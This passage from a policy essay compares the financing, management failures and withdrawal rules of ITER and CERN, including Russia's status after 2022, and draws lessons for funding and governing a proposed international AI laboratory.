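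The ITER Organization values each member's parts in the *ITER Unit of Account*, an in-house currency that succeeded the credits used in ITER's design years. Suppose South Korea and Europe each agree to make a part worth 100 units, and the work costs South Korea €150 million and Europe €250 million. Each gets credit for 100 units, so members keep any savings and bear any overruns.

Contributing parts instead of money is fair between members, but it hides the project's total cost because no member has to tell the others what its parts really cost.

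Governments had several reasons to prefer this system. Fusion for Energy's *What is the European contribution to ITER?* notes that a contribution in parts does not depend on the value of a member's currency. Fusion for Energy (2025) also presents its contracts as a way to give European companies new skills and build a competitive fusion industry. When ITER's designers estimated the cost in the *Plant Description Document* (2001), they already assumed that members would contribute mainly systems and components.

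ITER has still needed a lot of cash, partly because the parts have to be assembled and no member can do that in its own country. According to Fusion for Energy, by the end of 2024 Europe had committed €7.06 billion to contracts and agreements and had paid €2.46 billion directly to ITER, about a quarter of the combined total.

### One component: the vacuum vessel

The *vacuum vessel* is the steel chamber in which the fusion reaction will take place. Nine wedge-shaped sectors, each more than 14 metres high and weighing 440 tonnes, fit together in a ring. Each sector requires more than 1.6 kilometres of welding, with tolerances of a few millimetres at most.

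A laboratory with its own money would probably have ordered all nine sectors of ITER's vacuum vessel from one manufacturer, which could have applied what it learned from the first to the rest. ITER's members instead assigned seven to Europe and two to South Korea. In 2016 they agreed to move two of Europe's sectors to South Korea, which delivered its four between 2020 and November 2024. *Europe delivers final ITER vacuum vessel sector* (World Nuclear News, 2026) reported that the last of Europe's five reached the site in October 2026, 16 years after work on them began.

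Marc Lachaise, the director of Fusion for Energy, called the last delivery a high-tech component "made in Europe, by European companies" and said that knowledge and expertise mattered in the fusion race. A company that has made these sectors has a better chance of winning contracts for later fusion plants, so Europe had good reason to want the experience. But gaining it delayed the project for Europe and everyone else. Lachaise also said that the European team had built on lessons from the Korean sectors, but such lessons are harder to pass on between two continents than within one factory.

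Dividing the work created more *interfaces*, the places where one supplier's work has to fit another's. The nine sectors form a ring with nine joints. A single factory could have checked every joint itself, but with two suppliers, at least two joints connect a Korean sector to a European one. Before lowering a sector into place, workers also attach a thermal shield from South Korea and two large magnets from Europe or Japan. Parts from three members may therefore have to fit together in one module, although no single contractor is responsible for all of them.

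The first sectors to arrive did not match the design closely enough at the edges where welders join them, and ITER announced repairs in 2022. The ITER Organization (2025) reported that it was rethinking how to weld the sectors so that the metal would shrink less, and that a contractor would start the work in 2027.

Design changes are awkward too, because they can reopen the question of who makes what. ITER's 2024 plan replaces beryllium with tungsten on the inner wall, so the machine will need more heating power. This includes 48 extra *gyrotrons*, which heat the fuel with microwaves. The European Court of Auditors (2025) reports that Fusion for Energy, an EU body, offered to supply up to 16 of them if it could pay less cash in return, because it wanted to strengthen European industry in this technology. The offer may be a good one, but a laboratory with its own budget could have asked for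 bids instead.

Relying on several countries for parts can delay CERN's work as well. CERN pays cash for most of the current upgrade of the Large Hadron Collider, but the United States, Japan and Canada supply some of the equipment. According to CERN, late American components held up assembly in Canada in 2025, and Japanese magnets were late partly because of slow contracting. CERN expected special contributions worth 12.7 million francs to the upgrade that year and recorded 6.1 million. These sums are under 1 per cent of its revenue, so the delays are only a nuisance, whereas at ITER the same kind of delay affects most of the machine.

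ITER's troubles cannot all fairly be blamed on members paying in parts. Nobody had built a machine like it before, and a single manufacturer could also have made mistakes. Assembly has gone better recently. World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026) reported in July that ITER had installed the sixth of nine modules almost six months ahead of schedule.

### ITER's cost and schedule from 2001 to 2026

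According to Feore's *Brussels bets on fusion power* (2026), ITER was originally going to cost €5.9 billion and start operating in 2016. By 2016 the estimated construction cost had risen to about €20 billion. That year the members approved a new *baseline*, the official scope, schedule and cost against which they measure progress. It scheduled *first plasma*, when the machine would first produce the hot gas needed for fusion, for December 2025, and runs with deuterium and tritium for 2035 (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2017).

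| Date of estimate | Cost | What the figure covers | Schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original plan, based on the 2001 design | €5.9 billion | Construction, all members | Operation from 2016 |
| 2010 | €6.6 billion | Europe's share of construction | First plasma in 2018, then 2019 |
| 2016 | About €20 billion | Construction, all members | First plasma in December 2025; deuterium-tritium runs in 2035 |
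| 2017 | €18.2 billion (2017 prices) | Europe's spending on ITER and related work up to 2035 | As in 2016 |
| End of 2023 | €21.2 billion | Everything Europe has to deliver | As in 2016, though no longer realistic |
| 2024 baseline | €25.8 billion (2024 prices) | Everything Europe has to deliver | Research from 2034; deuterium-tritium runs in 2039; end of project in 2059 |
| Status in November 2026 | No newer estimate | – | Seven of nine modules installed; the last two due by mid-2027 |

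These figures are hard to compare because they cover different things at different prices, and news reports mix them up. Research Professional News (2018) wrote that ITER's construction costs had risen by more than €5 billion, or 82 per cent, since 2010. An 82 per cent rise from €6.6 billion is €5.4 billion, so these figures almost certainly refer to Europe's share, not the whole project.

According to the European Court of Auditors, Fusion for Energy expected at the end of 2023 that its obligations would cost €21.2 billion, or €21.6 billion in 2024 prices. A year later it expected €25.8 billion, a real increase of €4.2 billion, or 19 per cent, mainly because of the new baseline. Europe's share is five-elevenths, so this would imply a total of about €57 billion for ITER, but only if every member had the same costs as Europe.

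The ITER Council has not formally approved the 2024 baseline. In June 2024 it took note of the plan and let the project use it as a working schedule, without settling the costs. The auditors put the start of research in 2035, a year later than ITER does. They also point out that the ITER Agreement expires in 2042 and that the Council can extend it by ten years. Even if extended to 2052, the agreement would expire seven years before the project ends.

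The auditors also list funding as a risk, since Euratom and France may struggle to keep paying the higher contributions. Science|Business' *Commission proposes a five-fold budget increase beyond 2028* reports that the European Commission has proposed almost €4 billion for ITER from 2028 to 2032, or roughly €800 million a year.

Xinhua's *세계 최대 '인공태양' 건설 '착착'...내년 2분기 토카막 모듈 설치 완료 예정* (2026) reported on 29 November that all the large parts for the core of the ITER machine were on site. Workers had just spent 24 hours installing the seventh module, which weighed about 1,400 tonnes with its lifting gear. ITER plans to install the last two modules by the second quarter of 2027.

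### How the Atomic Development Authority would have paid its way

The 1946 proposals left the financing of the Atomic Development Authority (ADA) open, and the UN Atomic Energy Commission had not settled it by the end of that year.

The ADA might eventually have covered much of its costs by leasing fuel to governments and selling the large amount of energy its own reactors would have produced. But it would first have had to acquire the world's uranium mines and build plants in several countries. The consultants wanted to place those plants for strategic balance, which would probably have made them more expensive.

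The United States would also have contributed in kind by handing over Oak Ridge and Hanford, on which it had spent more than $1.5 billion during the war. The proposals had no formula for crediting this contribution against an American share. An AI body that took over existing data centres would have the same problem, and their owners would ask for compensation.

### A €35 billion laboratory under both rules

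Juijn and colleagues proposed a budget of €35 billion over three years for a European "CERN for AI", mainly to buy enough computing power to compete. The later blueprint from the Centre for Future Generations gives a range of €30–35 billion. Neither CERN nor ITER has had to raise money this fast. At €35 billion, the laboratory would cost almost €12 billion a year, about nine times what CERN's members now pay, and its three-year budget would exceed what Europe expects to spend on ITER over half a century.

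The table divides €35 billion first by CERN's 2026 percentages, as if the laboratory had the same members as CERN, and then by ITER's construction shares, as if it had a host and six other members.

| Payer | Share | Over three years | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CERN's rule** | | | |
| Germany | 20.4% | €7.2 billion | €2.4 billion |
| Britain | 15.1% | €5.3 billion | €1.8 billion |
| France | 13.0% | €4.5 billion | €1.5 billion |
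| Italy | 9.6% | €3.4 billion | €1.1 billion |
| Spain | 7.0% | €2.5 billion | €0.8 billion |
| The other 20 members together | 34.9% | €12.2 billion | €4.1 billion |
| **ITER's rule** | | | |
| Host | 45.5% | €15.9 billion | €5.3 billion |
| Each of six others | 9.1% | €3.2 billion | €1.1 billion |

Under CERN's rule, Germany would have to pay €7.2 billion over three years, and it has already balked at €4–5 billion for a collider that would take much longer to build. A government might value AI more than particle physics, but the sum would still be hard to find.

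ITER's rule makes sense only if the host is the European Union as a whole, because no single European country is likely to pay €15.9 billion. If the EU and the country with the site split the cost as Euratom and France do, the EU would pay €12.7 billion and that country €3.2 billion. The EU's share alone would exceed the entire 2021 to 2027 budget of Digital Europe, its main programme for digital technology, which the European Court of Auditors puts at €8.1 billion.

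ITER's equal shares would also suit the likely partners badly. The Centre for Future Generations suggests Britain, Switzerland and Canada as possible founding members from outside the EU. Switzerland would pay €3.2 billion under ITER's rule, compared with €1.3 billion under CERN's, while Britain would pay €2.1 billion less than under CERN's. CERN's rule is the better starting point because equal shares work best among a few large economies, and a European laboratory would have many members with economies of very different sizes.

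The Centre for Future Generations suggests funding the laboratory partly through core contributions from private partners, with extra income from licensing technology and renting out computing power. It would set the laboratory up as a *joint undertaking*, a type of EU body that governments and companies can fund together.

According to the European Court of Auditors, the private members of EuroHPC, the EU's joint undertaking for supercomputers, will miss their contribution target for the 2014–2020 EU research programme and may miss their current targets too. A laboratory that has to buy its chips in its first three years cannot wait to see whether companies pay.

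### What companies and the EU actually spend

The proposed budget is large for a public laboratory but small compared with what companies spend. When the Centre for Future Generations published its blueprint in early 2025, Microsoft planned to spend $80 billion on infrastructure that year, more than twice the laboratory's proposed budget for three years. OpenAI and its partners had just announced Stargate, a $100 billion investment in American data centres, although they had not yet secured all the money. Company spending has grown since then, and in February 2026 Amazon forecast capital spending of about $200 billion for the year, much of it for AI.

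*Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI*, by Reddel and Pataki, proposed using the European money to buy about 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 "superchips", spread over at most five sites, to make the laboratory competitive with the leading companies by 2026. Each GB200 contains two AI chips, so this would be 400,000 chips, or about 2 per cent of the 20.2 million that Epoch AI has counted worldwide. The year 2026 is now nearly over, and the laboratory does not exist. The same €35 billion would buy faster chips today, but it would probably no longer make the laboratory competitive with the leading companies, because those companies have kept investing.

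The EU has put much less money behind the slogan. In November 2025 the Commission committed €107 million, about 0.3 per cent of €35 billion, to launch RAISE, a pilot scheme for AI in science that officials have likened to CERN. The planned AI Gigafactories are a more serious commitment, but if the EU divided the full €10 billion of public money among seven of them, each would get about €1.4 billion. They would also rent out computing power instead of working as one laboratory.

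A public laboratory could still be useful despite this gap, because AI safety research may need far fewer chips than competing with Microsoft would. But governments that want a competitor to the largest companies have so far funded something much smaller. They would have to raise the budget several times over or choose a more modest aim.

### Could members pay in compute?

An AI laboratory could let its members contribute chips or computing time instead of money. CERN already has a version of this, in which institutes around the world pledge computing power to a grid that processes data from the Large Hadron Collider. In 2025, according to CERN, the experiments used everything the institutes had pledged, plus an extra 30 per cent from spare capacity.

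The grid works well because physicists can analyse each particle collision separately, so a computer in Italy need not wait for one in Canada. But the chips training a frontier model do have to wait for each other's results, and slow connections between countries would leave many of them idle. Members could usefully pledge time on their own computers for work that divides easily, such as testing finished models or running small experiments. For the largest training runs, the laboratory would need its chips in one place, or in a few places with very fast links between them.

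Members could instead ship chips to the laboratory. This would avoid the worst problem of the vacuum vessel, because chips of the same model are interchangeable. If one member failed to deliver a thousand chips, the laboratory could buy or rent a thousand elsewhere. The problem would return if each member insisted on sending chips from its own industry. Nvidia's chips and those of its Chinese rival Huawei need different software, and engineers would struggle to train one AI model efficiently on a mixture of the two.

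Most countries would have little reason to insist on contributing parts rather than money, since they do not make advanced AI chips. ITER's members wanted to build parts at home so that their companies would learn from the work. A country that buys Nvidia chips and sends them to a laboratory learns no more than it would by sending money. The United States and China are the main exceptions, and a laboratory that included both would probably have to choose one supplier or run separate systems.

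Chips also lose value quickly, which would make a fixed unit like ITER's a bad way to credit them. Suppose each member promises a certain amount of computing power, and the same money buys 40 per cent more of it every year. A member that delivers two years late pays about half as much (1 ÷ 1.4² = 0.51), and the laboratory goes without chips when it most needs them. If members promise a sum of money instead, the late member supplies more computing power, but still late. It would be better to count the hours of working compute each member provides each year and charge members cash for any shortfall.

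The members would also need to agree on what counts as a contribution. In some EU joint undertakings, companies can meet part of their obligations through "additional activities" that support the general aims but lie outside the joint programme and its budget. The European Court of Auditors does not audit these contributions and warns that they may be less effective. An AI laboratory with such a rule could report billions in contributions while its partners mostly continued their own research.

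The safest rule would require members to pay money unless they have already supplied compute that the laboratory's own engineers have tested. A member's late delivery would then do little harm, because the laboratory could use that member's money to rent chips. ITER did not have this option for its vacuum vessel, because replacement sectors could not be rented.

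## Continued operation: management failures, withdrawals and wars

ITER nearly failed because its director could not control the agencies through which members supplied parts. CERN lost two members in the 1960s and came close to losing Britain and Austria, usually over money. Both organizations survived largely because their members expected the next machine to give them something they could not get at home. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, CERN broke off cooperation with Russia but ITER did not, mainly because Russia was a member only of ITER.

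### ITER's management assessment of 2013

The ITER Agreement requires the Council to appoint an independent assessor of the project's management every two years. William Madia, who had directed two American national laboratories, led the 2013 assessment. His team warned that the project was "in a malaise and could drift out of control". Physics Today's *Turmoil at ITER continues* (2014) reports that the team called the leadership weak, criticised the absence of a baseline schedule and made 11 recommendations. The team urged the Council to speed up the search for a director-general to replace Osamu Motojima and to cut the number of senior managers. The other recommendations included stronger systems engineering, a nuclear safety culture and less bureaucracy, according to Fusion Power Associates, an American group that promotes fusion research.

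Some of the trouble came from how the members staffed the headquarters. *Nuclear physics pull together for fusion* explains that each member supplied a deputy director-general, who ran a large department and also acted as that member's official representative. A deputy might therefore have to choose between the project and their own government. The assessment described decision-making as "ill-defined and poorly implemented". Disputes between the headquarters, the members and their suppliers cost ITER tens of millions of euros.

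Robert Iotti, an American who chaired the ITER Council, argued that nobody was in charge. In his talk to the American Physical Society, *ITER--Is it a model For International Scientific Cooperation?*, he said that the director-general was responsible for everything in theory but could not control the domestic agencies in practice. Any one agency could block the director-general's decision, and ITER had no effective way to settle the dispute. He called the result "a loose collaboration of competing interests".

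Iotti thought ITER would have been in far better shape if it had started with a complete design, a cost estimate based on industry's figures, an experienced organisation and someone in charge. He did not conclude that the model was wrong. Better preparation would certainly have helped with the first three, but no one was in charge because the members had chosen a model that let each agency control its own work.

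Iotti and Motojima also disagreed about how much power the director had. Motojima said political pressure had sometimes kept him from giving important jobs to the best-qualified people. Iotti told Physics Today that Motojima had the power to appoint them and had not always been willing to resist the pressure. Both may be right, since a director who depends on seven governments has good reason to avoid a dispute with any of them.

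Madia's team told the Council to "start acting like the board of directors that you are". A team from India had raised many of the same problems in 2011, with little effect. In November 2013, the ITER Organization announced that the Council agreed with the findings of Madia's team and would hold an extraordinary meeting in February to consider an action plan.

The following April, Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the US Senate subcommittee that funded the American share, added to the pressure by threatening to eliminate the $150 million that the government had requested for 2015. The ITER Agreement did not allow the United States to withdraw until October 2017, but Congress could refuse to pay before then.

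### What changed under Bernard Bigot

The Council chose Bernard Bigot, the head of France's atomic energy commission, to replace Motojima. Science's *ITER fusion project names French nuclear official as new chief* notes that Bigot had been running an organisation of more than 16,000 people. He took over in March 2015, about 16 months after the Council accepted the assessment. The members' own assessors had called Motojima weak, but the members removed him only a few months before the end of his five-year term, which had started in mid-2010.

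Bigot insisted on more authority before he accepted the job. He set up an Executive Project Board, where he and the heads of the domestic agencies made decisions together. He also formed teams of headquarters and agency staff for work such as the buildings and the vacuum vessel, and obtained a reserve fund so that he could pay for necessary design changes without first asking seven governments which of them would bear the cost.

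Iotti noted that these changes stayed within the ITER Agreement. This made them quick, because the members did not have to ratify an amendment, but also fragile. The domestic agencies remained separate legal bodies that answered to their own governments, and the director's new authority lasted only as long as those governments accepted it.

### Defects and the French regulator's stop

The ITER Organization has legal immunities in its members' territory, but it must still follow French law on nuclear safety, radiation protection and licensing. France's nuclear safety authority therefore had to approve certain steps in advance, including welding the first sectors of the vacuum vessel together, because the welds would be hard to undo.

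In January 2022 the authority refused to let the welding begin. It was not satisfied with ITER's calculations of how much radiation would escape the machine, and it doubted that the concrete base could carry the weight if ITER had to add more shielding. It was also concerned that the edges of the first sectors fit poorly. ITER could continue other work, and in May it lowered the first complete module into the pit.

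Later that year ITER announced a second defect. Cooling pipes on the thermal shields, the panels that protect the very cold magnets from heat, had cracked at the welds. Chlorine left from manufacturing had corroded the stressed metal. ITER decided to repair all the affected parts, including those on the module already in the pit, which it lifted out in July 2023. Workers added metal to some of the sectors' edges, ground it off others, and fitted new pipes to the thermal shields.

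The stop delayed ITER but also helped it, because if the welding had started on time, the crew might have found the cracked pipes only after the shields were sealed inside the machine. The episode also shows the value of a regulator that does not answer to the project's members. The ITER Council had strong reasons to keep to its schedule, while the French authority was legally required to consider only safety.

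ITER began installing repaired modules in April 2025. The seventh, installed in November 2026, was the first the crew had to lower between two modules already in place. According to Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026), the crew held it 14 centimetres further out than its final position to widen the gaps. At the tightest point it still had less than 5 centimetres of clearance on each side. The ITER Organization told World Nuclear News in July that experience from each lift had made the next one faster and more predictable. The crew must still align the sectors and weld them into one sealed chamber, the step that the French authority stopped in 2022.

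### Countries that left CERN

Yugoslavia, one of CERN's founders, was the first member to leave, because it struggled to pay its contributions. CERN's *Member states* dates Yugoslavia's formal notice to 29 September 1961, exactly seven years after the Convention came into force. That was the earliest date the Convention allowed.

Spain joined in 1961 and soon had the same difficulty. CERN reduced Spain's contributions by 50 per cent in 1964, 35 per cent in 1965 and 20 per cent in 1966. In September 1966 the Spanish government asked for another 35 per cent reduction from 1967 onwards, and the Finance Committee refused (CERN's *Spain quits* reproduces the exchange). Spain then gave notice of withdrawal, asked CERN to suspend it while Spain looked for a way to stay, and confirmed in June 1969 that it had left at the end of 1968.

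Spain rejoined in 1983, and Serbia and Slovenia, which had been parts of Yugoslavia, became members in 2019 and 2025. According to CERN's *Spain rejoins*, the return brought a "renaissance" of particle physics in Spain, which created a national research programme for the field in the same year. CERN is not a neutral source, but Spain did have much to gain because it had no large accelerator of its own.

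### Britain's threat, 1985 to 1988

Britain was a more serious case because it was one of the largest contributors. In the early 1980s its share rose by about 15 per cent when CERN recalculated members' incomes. The pound then fell against the Swiss franc, which added another 15 per cent. Together they raised the cost by almost a third, and the money came from the budget that also funded the rest of British science.

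In June 1985 a committee under the chemist John Kendrew recommended that Britain cut its spending on particle physics by at least 25 per cent by 1991. The committee assumed that Britain could not reasonably leave CERN before 1989, when the laboratory was due to finish its next machine, the Large Electron–Positron Collider (LEP).

Kendrew's proposal was hard to carry out because contributions to CERN are based on national income, so Britain could not pay a quarter less while everyone else paid the same. As the physicist Christopher Llewellyn Smith argued, the proposal amounted to cutting CERN's whole budget by a quarter. Physics Today's *British particle physicists reject proposed cuts for CERN* reported that CERN would have lost less money if Britain had left. At Britain's present share, its departure would cost CERN 15 per cent of its contributions, compared with 25 per cent for a general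 cut. This weakened the British threat considerably, and a British delegate found no support in the Council for drastic cuts.

The threat led to a review of CERN's management by a panel under the French physicist Anatole Abragam, set up at Britain's urging. The panel severely criticised CERN's management, accounting and personnel policies but did not find savings large enough to satisfy Britain, according to Turney's 1987 article *Report Critical of CERN Fails to Identify Savings*. Around the same time, the British government's scientific advisers warned that they "would have no option" but to recommend withdrawal at some point unless the contribution fell substantially, The Scientist reported in *Funding Crisis Forces Britain Closer to Pulling Out of CERN*.

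Britain announced in December 1988 that it would stay in CERN. Kenneth Baker, the education secretary, told Parliament that CERN had made enough progress on the Abragam panel's reforms, though he expected more over the next year (Hansard, 1988). The reforms included an early departure scheme to reduce the staff and a new way of sharing costs. Britain got better management and some relief on its contribution, but far less than the 25 per cent cut Kendrew had recommended.

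### How new machines kept members interested

A new accelerator gives members a reason to stay in CERN but also raises costs. Physics Today's *Plans for Spain to rejoin CERN* (1982) notes that Spain resigned while the budget was rising every year to pay for the Super Proton Synchrotron. It applied to return when CERN was planning to build LEP on a flat budget. Britain refused in 1968 to help pay for the Super Proton Synchrotron but changed its mind two years later, after CERN found a cheaper way to build it next to the existing laboratory.

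Austria's attempt to leave CERN failed partly because of its timing. The Large Hadron Collider was due to start experiments in autumn 2009, and Austria had already helped pay for its construction. On 7 May that year the science minister, Johannes Hahn, proposed to withdraw and spend Austria's €16 million annual contribution on grants and smaller international projects. The contribution took up 70 per cent of Austria's money for international cooperation in the natural sciences. More than 20,000 people signed a petition against withdrawal, and Chancellor Werner Faymann overruled Hahn on 18 May (*Austria averts CERN withdrawal*, Physics Today, 2009).

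An American diplomatic cable, published by WikiLeaks (2009), suggests that the Austrian government had also realised late how much it would cost to leave. Critics put the cost at about €100 million, more than six years of Austria's contributions, mainly for its share of the collider and the pensions and health insurance of Austrian staff. Because the figure came from opponents of withdrawal, it may be too high.

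CERN's members will face the same choice over the next collider. Without a new machine to look forward to, physicists would have less reason to defend their countries' contributions. But a machine that is too expensive could drive out members, as happened with Spain.

### What the treaties charge a member that leaves

| | CERN | ITER |
|---|---|---|
| **Earliest notice** | Since September 1961 | Since October 2017; the host, Euratom, can never withdraw |
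| **When withdrawal takes effect** | End of the next financial year | End of the next financial year |
| **What the member still owes** | Contributions until it leaves | Its full share of construction, and of decommissioning if it leaves once the machine is running |
| **What it keeps** | Access to published results, but no share of the assets | Licences to use the project's intellectual property |
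| **Disputes** | International Court of Justice, unless the parties agree on another method | Consultation and mediation; arbitration only if both sides agree |

A CERN member that gave notice in December 2026 could leave at the end of 2027, but one that waited until January 2027 would have to stay until the end of 2028. A departing member therefore pays contributions for one to two years after giving notice, and the Convention sets no further exit fee. The Council can prevent members from leaving in the middle of a large project by setting a minimum period of participation in a new programme and a limit on spending during that period.

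When a country withdraws, the remaining members share the loss of its contribution. If Germany, the largest contributor, left CERN, the others would each have to pay about 26 per cent more to keep the budget the same. Under CERN's Convention, only countries that were still members would share any surplus if CERN later closed. A country that rejoined would also owe the special payment that CERN charges late joiners.

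ITER is much more expensive to leave because a member has to finish paying for the machine. A government that withdrew today would still have to deliver its parts but would lose its say in how the project used them. Under the ITER Agreement, published in the Official Journal of the European Union, it would keep the licences that the other members had granted.

These terms make formal withdrawal unattractive, but they do less to stop a member from paying late or too little. ITER cannot take a member to court or arbitration unless that member agrees. In 2014 the US government asked Congress for $150 million for ITER, down from the $199 million Congress had provided the year before, and the US ITER project director warned that the request would delay the work. CERN member states at least lose their vote if they fall far enough behind on their payments.

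### Russia at CERN after 2022

Russia had observer status at CERN but was never a member. World Nuclear News' *CERN's decision to end cooperation with Russian scientists criticised by Moscow* traces Russia's series of cooperation agreements with CERN back to 1993. The latest dated from 2019. Such agreements last five years and renew automatically unless one side gives written notice at least six months before they expire.

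The CERN Council suspended Russia's observer status on 8 March 2022, two weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine. In June CERN announced that it intended to let the agreements with Russia and its ally Belarus expire in 2024, but would keep watching events in Ukraine. The Council confirmed the decision in December 2023. According to CERN, cooperation ended on 27 June 2024 for Belarus and on 30 November 2024 for Russia.

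About 1,000 scientists from Russian institutes worked at CERN before the invasion. Several hundred of them belonged to the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research (JINR) in Dubna, near Moscow. JINR has 16 member countries and its own agreement with CERN. The Council left that agreement in place but allowed no new joint projects. About 90 of the other scientists found jobs with European or American institutes and could stay, but roughly 100 doctoral students had to leave.

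Physics Today's *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine* (2024) puts the cost of replacing Russia's planned contributions at 2.3 million Swiss francs a year, plus 50 million francs' worth of equipment over several years. The equipment cost is only about 4 per cent of what CERN's members pay in a year. CERN also had two and a half years to move Russian scientists' tasks and knowledge to other institutes.

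Supporters of the break pointed out that Russian scientific institutions had publicly backed the war. Tetiana Hryn'ova, a Ukrainian physicist who works on one of the CERN experiments, wanted the laboratory to cut ties with JINR too. She noted that JINR collaborated with at least 78 Russian institutes under foreign sanctions for obtaining or trying to obtain goods for the Russian military. Russia also supplies nearly 80 per cent of JINR's budget, so JINR is less independent of Russia than its status as an international organisation suggests.

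Critics thought CERN was abandoning its purpose, since European countries had founded it after the Second World War to bring scientists together. Hannes Jung, a German physicist, helped start a forum that defends scientific contact as a path to peace. Sasha Glazov, who grew up in Dubna, worried that young Russian physicists would go to China instead or use their skills in military work. The Council answered that an attack by one country on another went against the values on which CERN rested. Gerson Sher, who spent half a century promoting scientific cooperation with the Soviet Union and Russia, supported the break. He expected relations to resume after the war, and said that this one, unlike the Cold War, was "a hot war".

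The supporters have the better argument on CERN's relations with Russian state institutes, because the agreement gave those institutes status as well as access. The critics are right that individual scientists suffered for decisions they had not made. CERN recognised this and helped them find new employers, especially those who had signed statements against their government and could not safely go home.

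### Russia at ITER

Russia is a party to the ITER Agreement, which has no article on suspending or expelling a member. The other six members could add one only through an amendment ratified by every member, including Russia. The general law of treaties allows the other parties to act together against a country that seriously breaks a treaty. But the invasion of Ukraine did not break the ITER Agreement, and China and India would also have had to agree. Europe could not leave in protest either, because the host has no right to withdraw.

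CERN can expel a member only for failing to meet its obligations under the Convention, and a member could meet obligations such as paying its contributions while invading a neighbour. If Russia had been a full member in 2022, the Council might have struggled to find a legal ground for expelling it. CERN could act easily because Russia was not a member, had no vote, and had an agreement that was due to expire.

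ITER also needed Russian parts. A Chinese-language report from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, *俄库尔恰托夫研究所所长：俄方代表将在ITER管理机构中担任多职位* (2026), says Russia's main contribution is 25 systems, which more than 50 Russian organisations have helped produce. They include one of the large ring-shaped magnets that surround the vacuum vessel. Russia shipped it from St Petersburg in November 2022, nine months into the war.

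Alain Bécoulet, ITER's deputy director-general for science, said at a congress in St Petersburg in December 2026 that the project was impossible without Russia. Век's *Россия обеспечивает более 9% стоимости реактора ИТЭР и поставляет уникальные компоненты* (2026) reports that he told the state news agency TASS that Russia supplied components nobody else makes. He had reason to be polite to his Russian hosts. Losing those parts in 2022 would have meant a long delay while another member learned to make them. Losing them would matter less now that all the large parts for the core of the machine have reached the site.

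According to Euronews' *The Russian exception* (2026), the EU faces a dilemma because fusion has become a strategic priority for Europe, but ITER, the project on which it spends most, depends partly on Russian expertise and technology. Andersen's *Därför fortsätter samarbetet mellan ryska och europeiska forskare* (2026) contrasts ITER with the large parts of EU–Russian cooperation that ended after the invasion.

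The argument against keeping Russia in ITER is that Russia benefits considerably from taking part. It receives all of ITER's results, and Sputnik cites reports that Russia's greatest benefit was a domestic industry for superconducting materials, which carry electric current without resistance. Russian representatives will also hold several posts in ITER's management, according to Mikhail Kovalchuk, who heads the Kurchatov Institute, Russia's leading nuclear research centre. The ITER Agreement says that staff posts should broadly reflect members' contributions, so these posts are less of a concession than they may seem.

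On the other hand, expelling Russia would have hurt the remaining members more than Russia, which had already learned how to make the parts that the others still needed to receive. Keeping Russia in also means it continues to pay for a project with peaceful aims. This seems the stronger argument for 2022, and the other members had no lawful way to expel Russia anyway. The practical argument gets weaker as Russia delivers its remaining parts, but the legal obstacle remains.

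### Directors, assets and dependence in an AI body

CERN's Council can dismiss a director-general with the votes of two-thirds of its members. ITER needs all seven members to agree, so the member that nominated a failing director can protect him. An AI body should follow CERN, perhaps with a faster procedure for suspending a director, since 16 months is a long time in AI development. But a director might become unpopular for halting the training of a dangerous model, and replacing the director should not be enough to restart the training. Decisions to halt or resume training could belong to a separate safety authority, like the French regulator that stopped ITER.

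Senior staff should not represent their home governments. ITER's deputies did, which made it harder for the director to overrule them. In an AI laboratory, the same arrangement would also give each government a representative with access to the most sensitive work.

**Dividing the assets.** A member that withdraws from CERN or ITER leaves the machine behind, but a member that withdraws from an AI laboratory could take a copy of the model, even if it left the chips. ITER's rule that licences survive withdrawal would be risky for such a laboratory, because a country could join, wait for a powerful system and then leave with the right to use it. Members would need to agree that a country loses its access when it leaves, and the laboratory would need security that kept any one government from copying the model. One option is to encrypt the model and divide the keys among several members.

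ITER's ban on withdrawal by the host is worth copying, since the host of an AI laboratory would have physical control of the chips. But a treaty could not stop the host government from sending in its police. Members could reduce this danger by placing data centres in more than one country, though this would make large training runs less efficient.

The other ITER members had a practical reason to keep Russia in the project because they needed its parts, and the expected results gave Russia a reason to stay. This dependence fades as members deliver their parts. Dependence on AI chips would last longer because a laboratory has to replace them every few years, so an American government could keep threatening to withhold the next generation. Dependence holds a group together best when each member supplies something the others will keep needing. If only one member does, the dependence mainly gives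 that member leverage.

A body that restricts dangerous AI would depend above all on its members' restraint, and any member could withdraw. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires only three months' notice of withdrawal. North Korea announced its withdrawal in January 2003 and tested a bomb in October 2006. A notice period of one to two years, like CERN's, would give the other members more time to respond, provided the limits and inspections stayed in force until the period ended. A country that had decided to build a forbidden system might expel the inspectors on the first day, but the others would then know what it was doing.

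## How far the comparison with AI holds

Countries can copy the rules of older institutions only if AI resembles the technologies those institutions dealt with. In 2021 Zaidi and Dafoe listed the main differences between AI and early nuclear technology. Most of their list still holds, but they described AI as more public than nuclear technology, and that has become much less true. They left out the speed of AI development, which is now the most serious problem for anyone who wants to found an institution.

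| How AI differs from early nuclear technology | Parts of an institution it affects | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Private companies build it | Membership, verification | Harder to get information, easier to order inspections |
| It already earns a lot of money | Mandate, funding | Harder to restrict, easier to pay for |
| Anyone with access can copy a model | Verification, sharing of benefits | Harder to contain, easier to share |
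| Nobody outside can see a new model being tested | Verification | Harder |
| It has caused no disaster like Hiroshima | Founding | Probably harder |
| It changes faster | Founding, mandate | Harder |
| More capability may keep adding strategic advantage | Stages, sanctions, continued operation | Harder |
| Its accidents are harder to prevent | Mandate | Harder, because the body also needs safety research |
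| Today's great powers know more about each other | Founding | Easier |

Zaidi and Dafoe also thought that today's great powers had less sharply opposed interests than the United States and the Soviet Union did. That should help too, but the American government has not yet agreed to join an AI body.

### Private developers and their revenue

In the 1940s governments paid for nearly all nuclear work, though companies such as DuPont ran some of the American plants under contract. AI companies own their models, so a government that wants to know what a model can do usually has to ask the developer. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that the companies have been the main source of information about AI's risks, and that the Trump administration has encouraged them to police themselves. An international agency would also depend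 on the companies at first. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) warns that such an agency could end up serving the companies it was supposed to oversee.

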